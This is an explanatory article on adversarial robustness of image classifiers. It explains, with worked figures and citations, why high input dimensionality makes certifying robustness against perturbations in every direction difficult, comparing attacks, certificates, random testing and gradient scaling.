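# Why high input dimensionality makes neural networks hard to certify as robust against perturbations in every direction

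## What does it mean to certify a network in every direction?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, the weights, are learned from labelled examples. Since 2013 researchers have known that a change too small for a person to see can make such a network return a different label. These changes are rare among random ones but easy to find by deliberate search. Certifying a network at a particular picture means proving that no change below a stated size, whatever its pattern, alters the label there. A photograph of ordinary size consists of more than a hundred thousand numbers, but the number of inputs alone does not make certification hard, because one simple kind of classifier is easy to certify at any number of inputs.

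### Pictures as points, changes as directions

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green, blue) for a colour one. The length of this list is the input dimension, d. It is 28 x 28 = 784 for the grey handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, and 32 x 32 x 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, it is 150,528. Researchers usually divide each brightness value by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1, which makes one grey level 1/255, or about 0.004.

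A list of d numbers is also a point in a space with d axes. A perturbation is a second list of d numbers that moves the point when added to the first. Its direction is the pattern of the changes (this pixel up a little, that one down twice as much), and its size is how far the point moves. A norm is a rule for measuring that size. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general definition, and two cases matter most here. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change.

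As d grows, a perturbation of fixed l-infinity size can have a larger l2 size. If every number in the image changes by ε, the l-infinity size is ε, while the squares add up to d times ε², so the l2 size is ε times the square root of d. This is the largest l2 size that a perturbation with l-infinity size ε can have. RobustBench, the public leaderboard from which *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its robust models, tests CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity size of 8/255 and, separately, at an l2 size of 0.5. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 size of up to 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. On a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, the same l-infinity change can have an l2 size of up to 12.2.

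Conversely, an l2 perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly, changes each number in a CIFAR-10 image by a little over two grey levels, and each number in the larger image by a third of one. Dividing the l2 norm by the square root of d gives this per-pixel size. A claim that a network tolerates perturbations "of size 0.5" means very little unless it also specifies the norm and the dimension.

Under the l-infinity norm, the allowed perturbations fill a cube around the image. The cube has 2^d corners, one for each way of pushing every input value fully up or fully down. For CIFAR-10, that is a 925-digit number. Checking every corner is infeasible, and it would not be enough to certify a neural network anyway, because the label can change inside the cube even if it is the same at every corner.

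### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. A perturbation changes the label when it reduces the margin to zero, so an input's robustness depends on its initial margin and on how fast perturbations can shrink it.

The input gradient describes that speed. It is a vector of d numbers, each giving the rate at which a score (or the margin, or the training loss) changes as the corresponding input number changes. To first order, a perturbation changes the margin by the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its input. The largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can produce is called the dual norm of the gradient. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the formal definition. For l-infinity perturbations,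 the dual norm is the sum of the absolute gradient entries (the l1 norm), and for l2 perturbations it is the l2 norm of the gradient. Below, "sensitivity" means this dual norm.

A large margin alone does not make a network robust. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margin of a standard network, ResNet-56, around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin starts at 10.2 but falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, or a third of a grey level per input number. For the same image, the margin of a network with a built-in limit on its sensitivity falls slowly enough to guarantee the label out to 0.24. This is a single illustrative image, but in general the guaranteed distance depends on the margin divided by the sensitivity.

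### Attacks bound the distance from above, certificates from below

A network is robust at an input, within distance ε, if every point that close to the input gets the same label as the input. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, apply this condition to all points in the ball around the input, including unlikely ones. Equivalently, the network is robust for every ε smaller than the distance from the input to the nearest point with a different label. That distance is usually unknown for a trained network, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it.

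An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label. If it finds one of size 0.3, the distance from the input to the nearest input with a different label is at most 0.3. A failed search puts no bound on this distance, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that works.

The earliest experiments showed that a failed attack can be misleading. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues followed the gradient of a classifier's score to turn a handwritten "3" into an image that a linear classifier labelled "7", though it barely resembled a 7. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks looked much safer at first because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes,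 so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, it evaded the neural networks too.

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the effect in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found one that was hard to see. They got the image network AlexNet to classify assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two grey levels.

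A certificate proves that the label stays the same for all perturbations up to some size, called the certified radius, so the nearest error is at least that far from the input. Most practical certifiers are incomplete, which means that they may give up without an answer. Mangal and colleagues stress that such a failure does not imply that an adversarial example exists.

The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares them for one family of certification methods. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or adversarially (on perturbed inputs from an attack), the smallest perturbation the attack found was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. These figures are old, and they don't show whether the gap came from loose certified bounds or weak attacks. Attacks certainly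 contribute, since an exact method in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack had missed, mostly where the nearest error was close to the edge of the allowed region.

### From one image to a test set

Researchers summarise robustness by fixing a radius and counting test images. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and keeps labelling the same way throughout the ball of that radius. Researchers want this figure but can rarely compute it for large networks. Certified robust accuracy counts only the correctly labelled images with a proof that the label holds throughout the ball, so it can understate robust accuracy. Empirical robust accuracy counts the images that keep their correct label under the strongest attacks tried, so it is at least as high as robust accuracy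 and may drop when someone finds a better attack.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both measures for teacher-student pairs of networks with the same seven-layer design. They trained the teacher adversarially, and trained the student using the teacher's guidance and a penalty on a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. They obtained the empirical figure with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

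| Images, l-infinity radius | Network | Accuracy without perturbation | After AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

On MNIST, the student's true robust accuracy lies between 98.53% and 98.55%, a gap of two images in ten thousand. The teacher does slightly better under attack, yet the verifier could prove almost nothing about it. The "about 0%" figure is uncertain because it rests on ten images, none of which the verifier settled within 1,000 seconds. A verifier able to settle a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about one time in eighteen. Even so, the contrast is very large, and the two networks differ only in their training, not in their input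 dimension or architecture. On CIFAR-10, making the student provable lowered its ordinary accuracy by more than nine points.

At the larger standard radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%. The best empirical accuracy is 74%, according to Brau and colleagues, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million computer-generated images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that network first on RobustBench. The two results come from different networks, so the 34-point gap does not measure how loose the bounds are for either one.

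### Robust, certifiable and correct are separate properties

Brau and colleagues insist that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. The MNIST teacher, for example, may well be robust at nearly every image, but nobody has a workable way to prove it. Correctness is separate from both. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input has an unlimited certified radius everywhere but is right about a tenth of the time on CIFAR-10. A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so the accuracy measures above also require it to be correct.

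Even when a certification proof is correct, the program that implements it may not be. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which attacks found adversarial examples.

### The classifier that anyone can certify

For a linear classifier the two bounds meet. Such a classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total: f(x) = w·x + b. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by exactly w·δ, wherever x happens to be. Suppose each input may change by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the contributions push the score the same way. The total effect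 is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the label changes once this reaches |f(x)|. The largest safe ε is therefore

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ for l-infinity perturbations, and |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂ for l2 perturbations,

where the l2 case follows from pushing straight along w. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove the general rule: the distance to the boundary is the absolute score divided by the dual norm of the weights. With 784 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a score of 1, the l-infinity radius is 1/7.84, about 0.13, and the l2 radius is 1/0.28, about 3.6. With more than two classes one repeats the calculation for each rival class, using the difference between the two weight vectors, and keeps the smallest result.

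This calculation stays easy in high dimension. For a 224-by-224 colour image, it is a sum of 150,528 terms, and it covers every direction exactly. The dimension need not affect the radius either. If all the weight is on one pixel, the radius is the same whether the image has ten numbers or a million.

Even when a classifier is linear and its certificate is exact, the certified radius can be small. In MNIST experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, an average per-pixel distortion of only 0.062 was enough to make a linear classifier with 7.4% test error misclassify every image. Their small multilayer networks needed about the same distortion (0.058 and 0.065). Penalizing large weights much more heavily during training raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.14, but also raised its test error to 20%.

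The linear case is easy because the gradient is w everywhere, so the slope at the image is also the slope at every point around it. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the slope at the image is only a local estimate. Luo and colleagues state that, for smooth functions in the l2 case, the most a function can change per unit of distance is the largest gradient norm it reaches anywhere in the region. Certifying a network therefore requires an upper bound on its gradient norm, or some substitute for one, that holds throughout a d-dimensional ball, including the many points that will never be tested.

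## Why do random tests miss the directions that matter?

Repeatedly adding random noise to an image and checking whether the label changes is a poor way to test a network in every direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, including the one that leads straight to the nearest wrong label. A network can therefore pass millions of random tests on an image and still fail on a well-chosen change a hundred times smaller than the noise.

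### A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the worst one

Suppose an arrow of length 1 points in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. The squares of its d components add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical component has a size of about 1/√d. The same holds for the arrow's component along any fixed direction, because we can rotate the axes so that one lies along that direction. For an MNIST digit, with d = 784, the typical component is 1/28, so the arrow is about 88 degrees from the fixed direction. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the typical component is 1/388 and the angle is 89.85 degrees.

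Components much larger than the typical size are rare. A bound used in the proofs of *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) implies that the component reaches c times its typical size in at most a fraction c·exp((1 − c²)/2) of random directions. For c = 5, this limit is about 3 in 100,000, whatever the dimension.

Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat near the image and lies at a distance r. The worst-case perturbation points straight at the boundary and has length r. A perturbation of length t in a random direction moves the image only about t/√d closer to the boundary or further from it, so it needs a length of about r√d to cross. For the 224-by-224 colour image, random noise must be about 388 times as long as the worst-case perturbation.

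The two square roots cancel, so the noise has to change each input number by about r. If the boundary is at an l2 distance of 0.5, random noise must change each number by about half the brightness range to reach it, while a worst-case perturbation spread evenly across the input changes each number by only a third of a grey level.

Suppose a tester uses random noise ten times as large as the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, the noise crosses it only when its component towards the boundary exceeds one tenth of its total length. This happens for about one random perturbation in 400 at MNIST's dimension, one in 70 million at CIFAR-10's, and fewer than one in 10^300 for the 224-by-224 colour image.

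In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far MNIST images lie from the decision boundaries of trained classifiers. The boundary was closest in the direction that an attack had found, further away towards the nearest test image of another class, and furthest towards random images. The direction of a perturbation, and not just its size, also affects what human viewers see. In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) shows three perturbations of one picture, each with an l2 size of 3.96. One turns the picture into an example of a different class, another turns it into rubbish, and the random one leaves its class unchanged.

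None of this makes random testing meaningless. If a network passes a million independent random tests at an image, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million such perturbations change the label. But this puts no limit on the worst case, because the damaging perturbations may make up a far smaller share than that. High dimension even makes the random test easier to pass. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains a proof that the cost of being robust to all but a fixed share of random perturbations vanishes as d grows, whereas the cost of worst-case robustness does not. (Randomized smoothing, a certification method covered later, does get a proof out of random noise, but the proof applies to a vote over many noisy copies of the image.)

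### A little choice recovers most of the damage

Fawzi and colleagues studied the cases between pure noise, where an attacker has no choice of direction, and a worst-case attack, where the attacker can choose any direction. They picked m random directions, which span an m-dimensional subspace, and looked for the smallest perturbation within that subspace that changes the label.

For a flat boundary the answer again follows from squared components. Consider the unit arrow that points straight at the boundary. Each of the m axes of the subspace captures about 1/d of its squared length, so the part of the arrow inside the subspace has a length of about √(m/d). The best available move follows that part, and it reaches the boundary after a distance of about

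r · √(d/m).

Setting m = 1 gives the factor of √d for random noise, and setting m = d gives the worst case. Because of the square root, the perturbation has to be only ten times the worst-case size when m is 1% of d. In the example above, that is a little over three grey levels per number, which is still hard to see. The estimate is also tight. For a linear classifier with ten classes and m = 250, the true distance is between 0.85 and 1.22 times r√(d/m) with a probability of at least 97.8%, according to the formulas of Fawzi and colleagues.

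A curved boundary could break this rule, since a random direction has to travel a long way before it crosses, and the boundary may bend in the meantime. Fawzi and colleagues therefore limit the curvature, κ. They define it through the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary while touching it: κ is one over that ball's radius, at the point of the boundary where the radius is smallest. A flat boundary has κ = 0. Their result holds if every rival class whose boundary is near enough to matter satisfies

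κ · r ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d),

where r is the distance to that class's boundary and ζ is a constant close to 1 when m is large. The smallest perturbation in the subspace then stays, with high probability, between 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(d/m), give or take factors that are also close to 1 for large m. For m = 0.01d, the ball's radius must be at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For pure noise on a 224-by-224 colour image it must be more than 750,000 times that distance.

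Nobody has verified this demanding condition for a real network, so the evidence that real networks follow the √(d/m) rule is experimental. Fawzi and colleagues considered κ too hard to estimate in high dimension and plotted two-dimensional slices instead. In those slices, the boundaries looked nearly straight except where three classes meet, and the condition allows such corners because it considers only two classes at a time. The theorem also assumes a smooth boundary, so it does not strictly cover the many networks whose boundaries are made of flat facets joined at sharp creases.

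Experiments support the square-root rule well. Fawzi and colleagues tested two small networks, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones (VGG-F and VGG-19) for ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. For each of 1,000 images per network, they compared the smallest perturbation they could find inside a random subspace with the smallest they could find anywhere. With m at 1% of d, where the rule predicts a ratio of 10, the average ratios were between 10.4 and 11.0. For subspaces from a quarter of d down to 1/64, the averages were within 6% of the prediction. Individual results varied more on MNIST, where 1% of the dimensions is only about eight. The search used for both distances can miss smaller perturbations, so the ratios carry some error of unknown size, but such errors seem unlikely to reproduce a square-root law across four networks.

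Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, computed boundary curvature directly for CIFAR-10 networks with smooth units. They found that the boundaries curved much more in subspaces built from damaging directions than in random subspaces. A boundary can therefore curve substantially overall and still be close to flat inside a random subspace, which may explain why the rule holds so well.

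*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) cites SimBA, an attack that altered as few as 1,665 randomly chosen numbers out of roughly 150,000 in ImageNet pictures and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. The paper also notes that an attack restricted to a subspace must fail if the subspace is perpendicular to the gradient, because moving within it brings the image no closer to the boundary, at least to first order. A random subspace is hardly ever perpendicular to the gradient. By the paper's bound, the chance that a random 1% of the dimensions captures less than half the expected part of the gradient is below 10^−80 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

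The factor of ten applies to l2 perturbations only. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran a standard gradient attack inside random subspaces, on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that its success rate depends almost entirely on one quantity,

ε · (m/d)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where ε is the allowed size in the lp norm. For l2 this is ε√(m/d), in line with Fawzi and colleagues. For l-infinity it is ε·m/d, so an attacker confined to 1% of the input numbers needs changes 100 times larger, not ten. The linear classifier explains the difference: a random 1% of the inputs carries about 1% of the sum of absolute weights that sets its l-infinity radius. (For the l1 norm the pattern partly breaks down.)

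Godfrey and colleagues add that attack success falls sharply only when the attacker controls less than about 10% of the dimensions. That threshold must depend on the perturbation sizes they tried, because in their formula a larger perturbation size ε can make up for a smaller number of controlled dimensions m.

### Exhaustive testing needs at least 2^d directions

A tester could replace random directions with a systematic grid, dense enough that every possible direction lies within 30 degrees of a tested one. This would work well for a flat boundary. The tested direction nearest to the worst one would have a component of at least cos 30° ≈ 0.87 along it, so a perturbation at most about 15% larger than the worst-case one would cross the boundary.

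There are too many directions to test a complete grid, in which every direction lies within 30 degrees of a tested one. The directions within 30 degrees of a tested one form a cap on the unit sphere. The cap's rim has radius sin 30° = 1/2, and the cap bulges less than a hemisphere with the same rim, so it has less area. In d dimensions, a sphere's surface area is proportional to its radius to the power d − 1, so the cap covers less than ½ · (½)^(d−1) = 2^(−d) of all directions. A complete grid therefore needs more than 2^d directions.

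For MNIST that is about 10^236. For CIFAR-10 it is as large as the number of corners of the l-infinity cube, and for a 224-by-224 colour image it has more than 45,000 digits. Even if the tester uses a coarser grid, accepting directions up to 60 degrees off and so perturbations twice the worst-case size, MNIST still needs more than 10^49.

This limit applies to blind testing, where the tester sees only the labels at the points tried, and not to certification in general. A linear classifier has just as many directions, but a tester who knows its weights can calculate the worst one.

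### Counting the sensitive directions

Damaging directions make up a tiny share of all directions, but an image can still have many of them. One way to count them is to find how many mutually perpendicular directions lead to a wrong label within a given perturbation size ε. Tramèr and colleagues prove a limit for a flat decision boundary at distance r from the image. A direction works if its component towards the boundary is at least r/ε. The squares of these components over perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/r)² of the directions can work. This maximum, rounded down and capped at the input dimension d, is attainable. An attacker who may use five times the worst-case size (ε = 5r) has 25 such directions, whether the image has 784 numbers or 150,528.

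On MNIST, with an l2 limit of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular damaging directions for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. For convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the average was 15 directions, 2 of which also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions also fooled the fully connected network in 99% of cases. A limit of 5 is generous, though, because a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a digit, changes each pixel by about 46 grey levels.

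Paiton and colleagues object to these counts because Tramèr and colleagues cut pixel values back to the allowed range after constructing their perpendicular directions, which changes the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this step on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. Their own method keeps pixels within the allowed range while it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on. It found 50 directions for each of the 100 CIFAR-10 images they tried, at which point they stopped the search. It found fewer than 30 for more than 95% of their MNIST images. Input dimension may have little to do with this difference between the datasets, because most MNIST pixels are already at the edge of the allowed range, which hampers the search.

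The later directions are nearly as damaging as the first. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 networks when Paiton and colleagues perturbed each image along the first or the tenth direction found for it.

| l2 size | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
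| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

Finding fifty directions this way also suggests that the boundary bends around the image, though an inexact search could account for some of them. With a single flat boundary, the first direction would point straight at it, and no direction perpendicular to the first would reach it. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat boundaries between an image's class and the others, so an exact search would find at most nine directions, ignoring pixel limits.

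Paiton and colleagues also sampled random mixtures of the fifty directions and found that the boundary was still close by, at distances that grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. They had to leave out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the allowed pixel range, which were up to 60% of the sample for the ordinary network. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the early idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

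Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report a much larger figure in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from images of pure noise, followed the gradient until the network assigned a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread over. The images spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with roughly 10 for real photographs of one class. The network figures describe the whole region that a network assigns to a class, so they don't conflict with the 50 directions around a single photograph. The 3,060 is also partly a result of the method. The starting noise already fills all 3,072 dimensions, and a slight change is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the final images keep most of their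 original spread.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested how much a few specific directions matter by removing them from adversarial perturbations. For each MNIST image, they used the network's weights and the units active on that image to compute a subspace with fewer dimensions than the network has layers. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in this subspace lowered the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it only to 25.42%.

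## Why do tiny changes to many inputs add up to a large effect?

Changing one pixel of a photograph by a hundredth of the brightness range barely moves a classifier's score, but changing every pixel by that amount can move it a lot if all the changes push the score in the same direction, because their effects add up. How much this total effect grows with image size depends on the size of the weights and on how the perturbation's size is measured. For a network with standard random initial weights, the worst-case effect grows like the square root of the input dimension d if the change per pixel is fixed, but does not grow with d if the perturbation's l2 norm is fixed.

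### The linear argument

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples if the input has many dimensions, whereas researchers had first suspected the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They started by noting that digital images usually store each brightness value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than one grey level. A sensible classifier should therefore not react when every input number changes by less than that.

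A linear classifier can react strongly all the same. Its worst-case shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or

ε · m · d,

where m is the average absolute weight. The l-infinity size of the perturbation is ε however many inputs there are, while its effect grows in proportion to d. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent picture. A linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger signals.

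"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that neural networks are close enough to linear for tiny input changes to add up as they do in a linear model, since designers favour nearly linear units because they are easy to train. As evidence, the paper offered the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation and fools the network even though it treats the network as linear.

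Random changes don't add up in this way, because their contributions to the score have mixed signs and mostly cancel. As a result, adding random noise to MNIST training images did little to protect networks in tests by Goodfellow and colleagues. An ordinary network got 89.4% of their adversarial images wrong. Two networks, each trained with a different kind of random noise, got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%.

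### Starting weights shrink as inputs multiply

The shift ε · m · d is proportional to d only if the average weight m stays the same as inputs are added. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) points out that m shrinks as d grows. Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually drawn with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs each neuron reads, so that signals stay at about the same strength from layer to layer. A neuron with d inputs therefore starts with weights of typical size 1/√d, and the sum of their absolute values grows like √d instead of d.

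Suppose the weights are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/d. Their average absolute value is √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.80/√d, so changing every input by 0.01 can shift the score by up to about 0.01 × 0.80 × √d. If the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is 0.01 times the l2 norm of the weights, which is close to 1 at any dimension. The last column below gives the largest possible shift when the l2 norm of the change is limited to 0.5.

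| Input | d | Every number changed by 0.01, worst signs | Every number changed by 0.01, random signs | l2 size 0.5, worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 224-by-224 colour image | 150,528 | 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Whether a shift of 0.22 or 3.1 matters depends on the size of the original score. If the root-mean-square brightness of the image is 0.5, the score is typically about 0.5 in magnitude at any dimension, because it is also a sum of terms with random signs. The worst-case change of 0.01 flips the sign of the score for about a third of such random classifiers at d = 784 and for practically all of them at d = 150,528. The random change flips the sign for fewer than one in a hundred at either dimension.

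### When the score grows as fast as the damage

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) agreed that the worst-case shift grows with the number of inputs, d, but objected that the score w·x grows too. If both grow in proportion to d, their ratio stays the same and a larger image is no easier to attack.

Whether they are right depends on how the weights relate to the image. If the two are unrelated, as with the random classifiers above, the terms of w·x mostly cancel, and the worst-case shift outgrows the score by a factor of √d. If the weights match a pattern in the image, the terms add up and the score grows as fast as the worst-case shift.

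Tanay and Griffin found that adding inputs made almost no difference to how much each pixel had to change to fool a linear classifier. They trained one classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s on ordinary 28-by-28 MNIST images, and another on copies enlarged by interpolation to 200 by 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations with an l2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The weight pattern learned from the large images looked like an enlarged copy of the small one, so it matched the large digits as well as the small pattern matched the small digits.

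They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples at all. The images are 100 pixels square, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is either all black or all white. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to change each of the 5,000 pixels in the right half by 0.5. That turns the right half mid-grey, so a person would be unsure of the class too, and this would still be true if the images had a million pixels.

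A linear classifier with many inputs is fragile only if the sum of its absolute weights is also large compared with its score. Random starting weights guarantee this in high dimension, but weights learned from data may not. Tanay and Griffin also note that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. Those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint noise, and the linear argument alone does not explain the difference.

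### From one neuron to a whole network

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss (the error measure minimized in training) with respect to the input takes the place of the weight vector. To first order, the largest increase in loss that a perturbation of size ε can cause is ε times the dual norm of this gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues work out how large that norm is for untrained networks.

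Their Theorem 4 covers fully connected networks, in which every neuron reads all the outputs of the layer before. The neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive signals on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network each entry of the gradient has a typical size of 1/√d, so the lq norm of the whole gradient is proportional to

d^(1/q − 1/2).

The relevant norm grows like √d for l-infinity perturbations, where q = 1, but does not depend on d for l2 perturbations, where q = 2 and the exponent is zero.

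Theorem 5 extends this to any feedforward arrangement of linear connections and ReLUs. The l2 norm of each score's gradient is again independent of d. The formula for the other norms assumes that the paths from each input number to the output pass through neurons with the same numbers of inputs. Fully connected networks satisfy this symmetry condition exactly. Convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the image, satisfy it except near the image's edges. Corollary 6 applies the result to any stack of convolutional and fully connected layers, including layers that skip positions to shrink the image.

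The theorems rest on five assumptions. The first three are that each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by its neuron's number of inputs (He initialization), that weights in different layers are independent, and that any two weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated. Standard initialization satisfies all three. The fourth is that the neurons fall into layers that no path crosses twice, and the fifth is that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights. Real networks satisfy the fifth only approximately. Training breaks the independence of the weights, so the theorems are only a rough guide to trained networks, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same √d growth after ordinary training.

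A short calculation shows why depth, width and wiring make no difference. The effect of one input number on the output is a sum over all the paths that connect them, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is active. When this sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the products of different paths average to zero because the weights are uncorrelated with mean zero. This leaves a sum of squares, one for each path, in which a neuron with k inputs contributes a factor of 2/k from the variance of its weight and a factor of 1/2 from the chance that its ReLU is active, for a combined factor of 1/k.

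A random walk can start at the output and move backwards, choosing one of each neuron's k inputs with equal probability. Its chance of following a particular path is the product of those same factors 1/k. The walk must end at some input number, so the chances of all the paths add up to 1. The expected squared l2 norm of the gradient is therefore 1, whatever the network's structure. Under the symmetry condition, each input number contributes an equal share of 1/d, so a typical gradient entry has size 1/√d.

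In an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, for example, each pixel has 100 paths to the output, and each path contributes 1/100 × 1/784. Doubling the hidden layer doubles the number of paths and halves the contribution of each.

The theorems don't cover some common designs. Average pooling replaces each block of k neighbouring values with their mean, so its weights are fixed at 1/k, which is smaller than the typical random weight of 1/√k. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that each such layer divides the gradient norm by √k. If average pooling alone reduced each channel of the image to a single number, the growth with d would disappear at initialization. After training, their pooled networks were more robust than the others, but less so than this result predicts. Residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, violate the theorems' assumption about weight variance,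 though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply.

Using smaller starting weights everywhere would not help, because in a deep network the signal would die out before it reached the output, and training would fail. A large loss gradient also does not prove that a nearby input is misclassified, because in a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the loss and its gradient but not the predicted labels. Proving that a misclassified input is nearby requires comparing the gradient of the score with the score itself, as the theorems on random networks below do.

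### Which perturbations count as the same size?

Under these theorems, a network with more inputs has no steeper slope as measured by the l2 norm. The worst-case effect of an l2 perturbation grows only because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allow a larger perturbation in a larger image. Their rule for the lp norm is

ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p),

where ε_∞ is a fixed change per input number. For l2 perturbations the limit is ε_∞√d, and the gradient norm stays constant. For l-infinity perturbations the limit is constant, and the gradient norm grows like √d. For l1 perturbations the limit grows like d, while the relevant gradient norm (its largest entry) shrinks roughly like 1/√d. The product is about ε_∞√d every time. Anyone who keeps the l2 limit at 0.5 for images of all sizes should expect no growth at all in a freshly initialized network.

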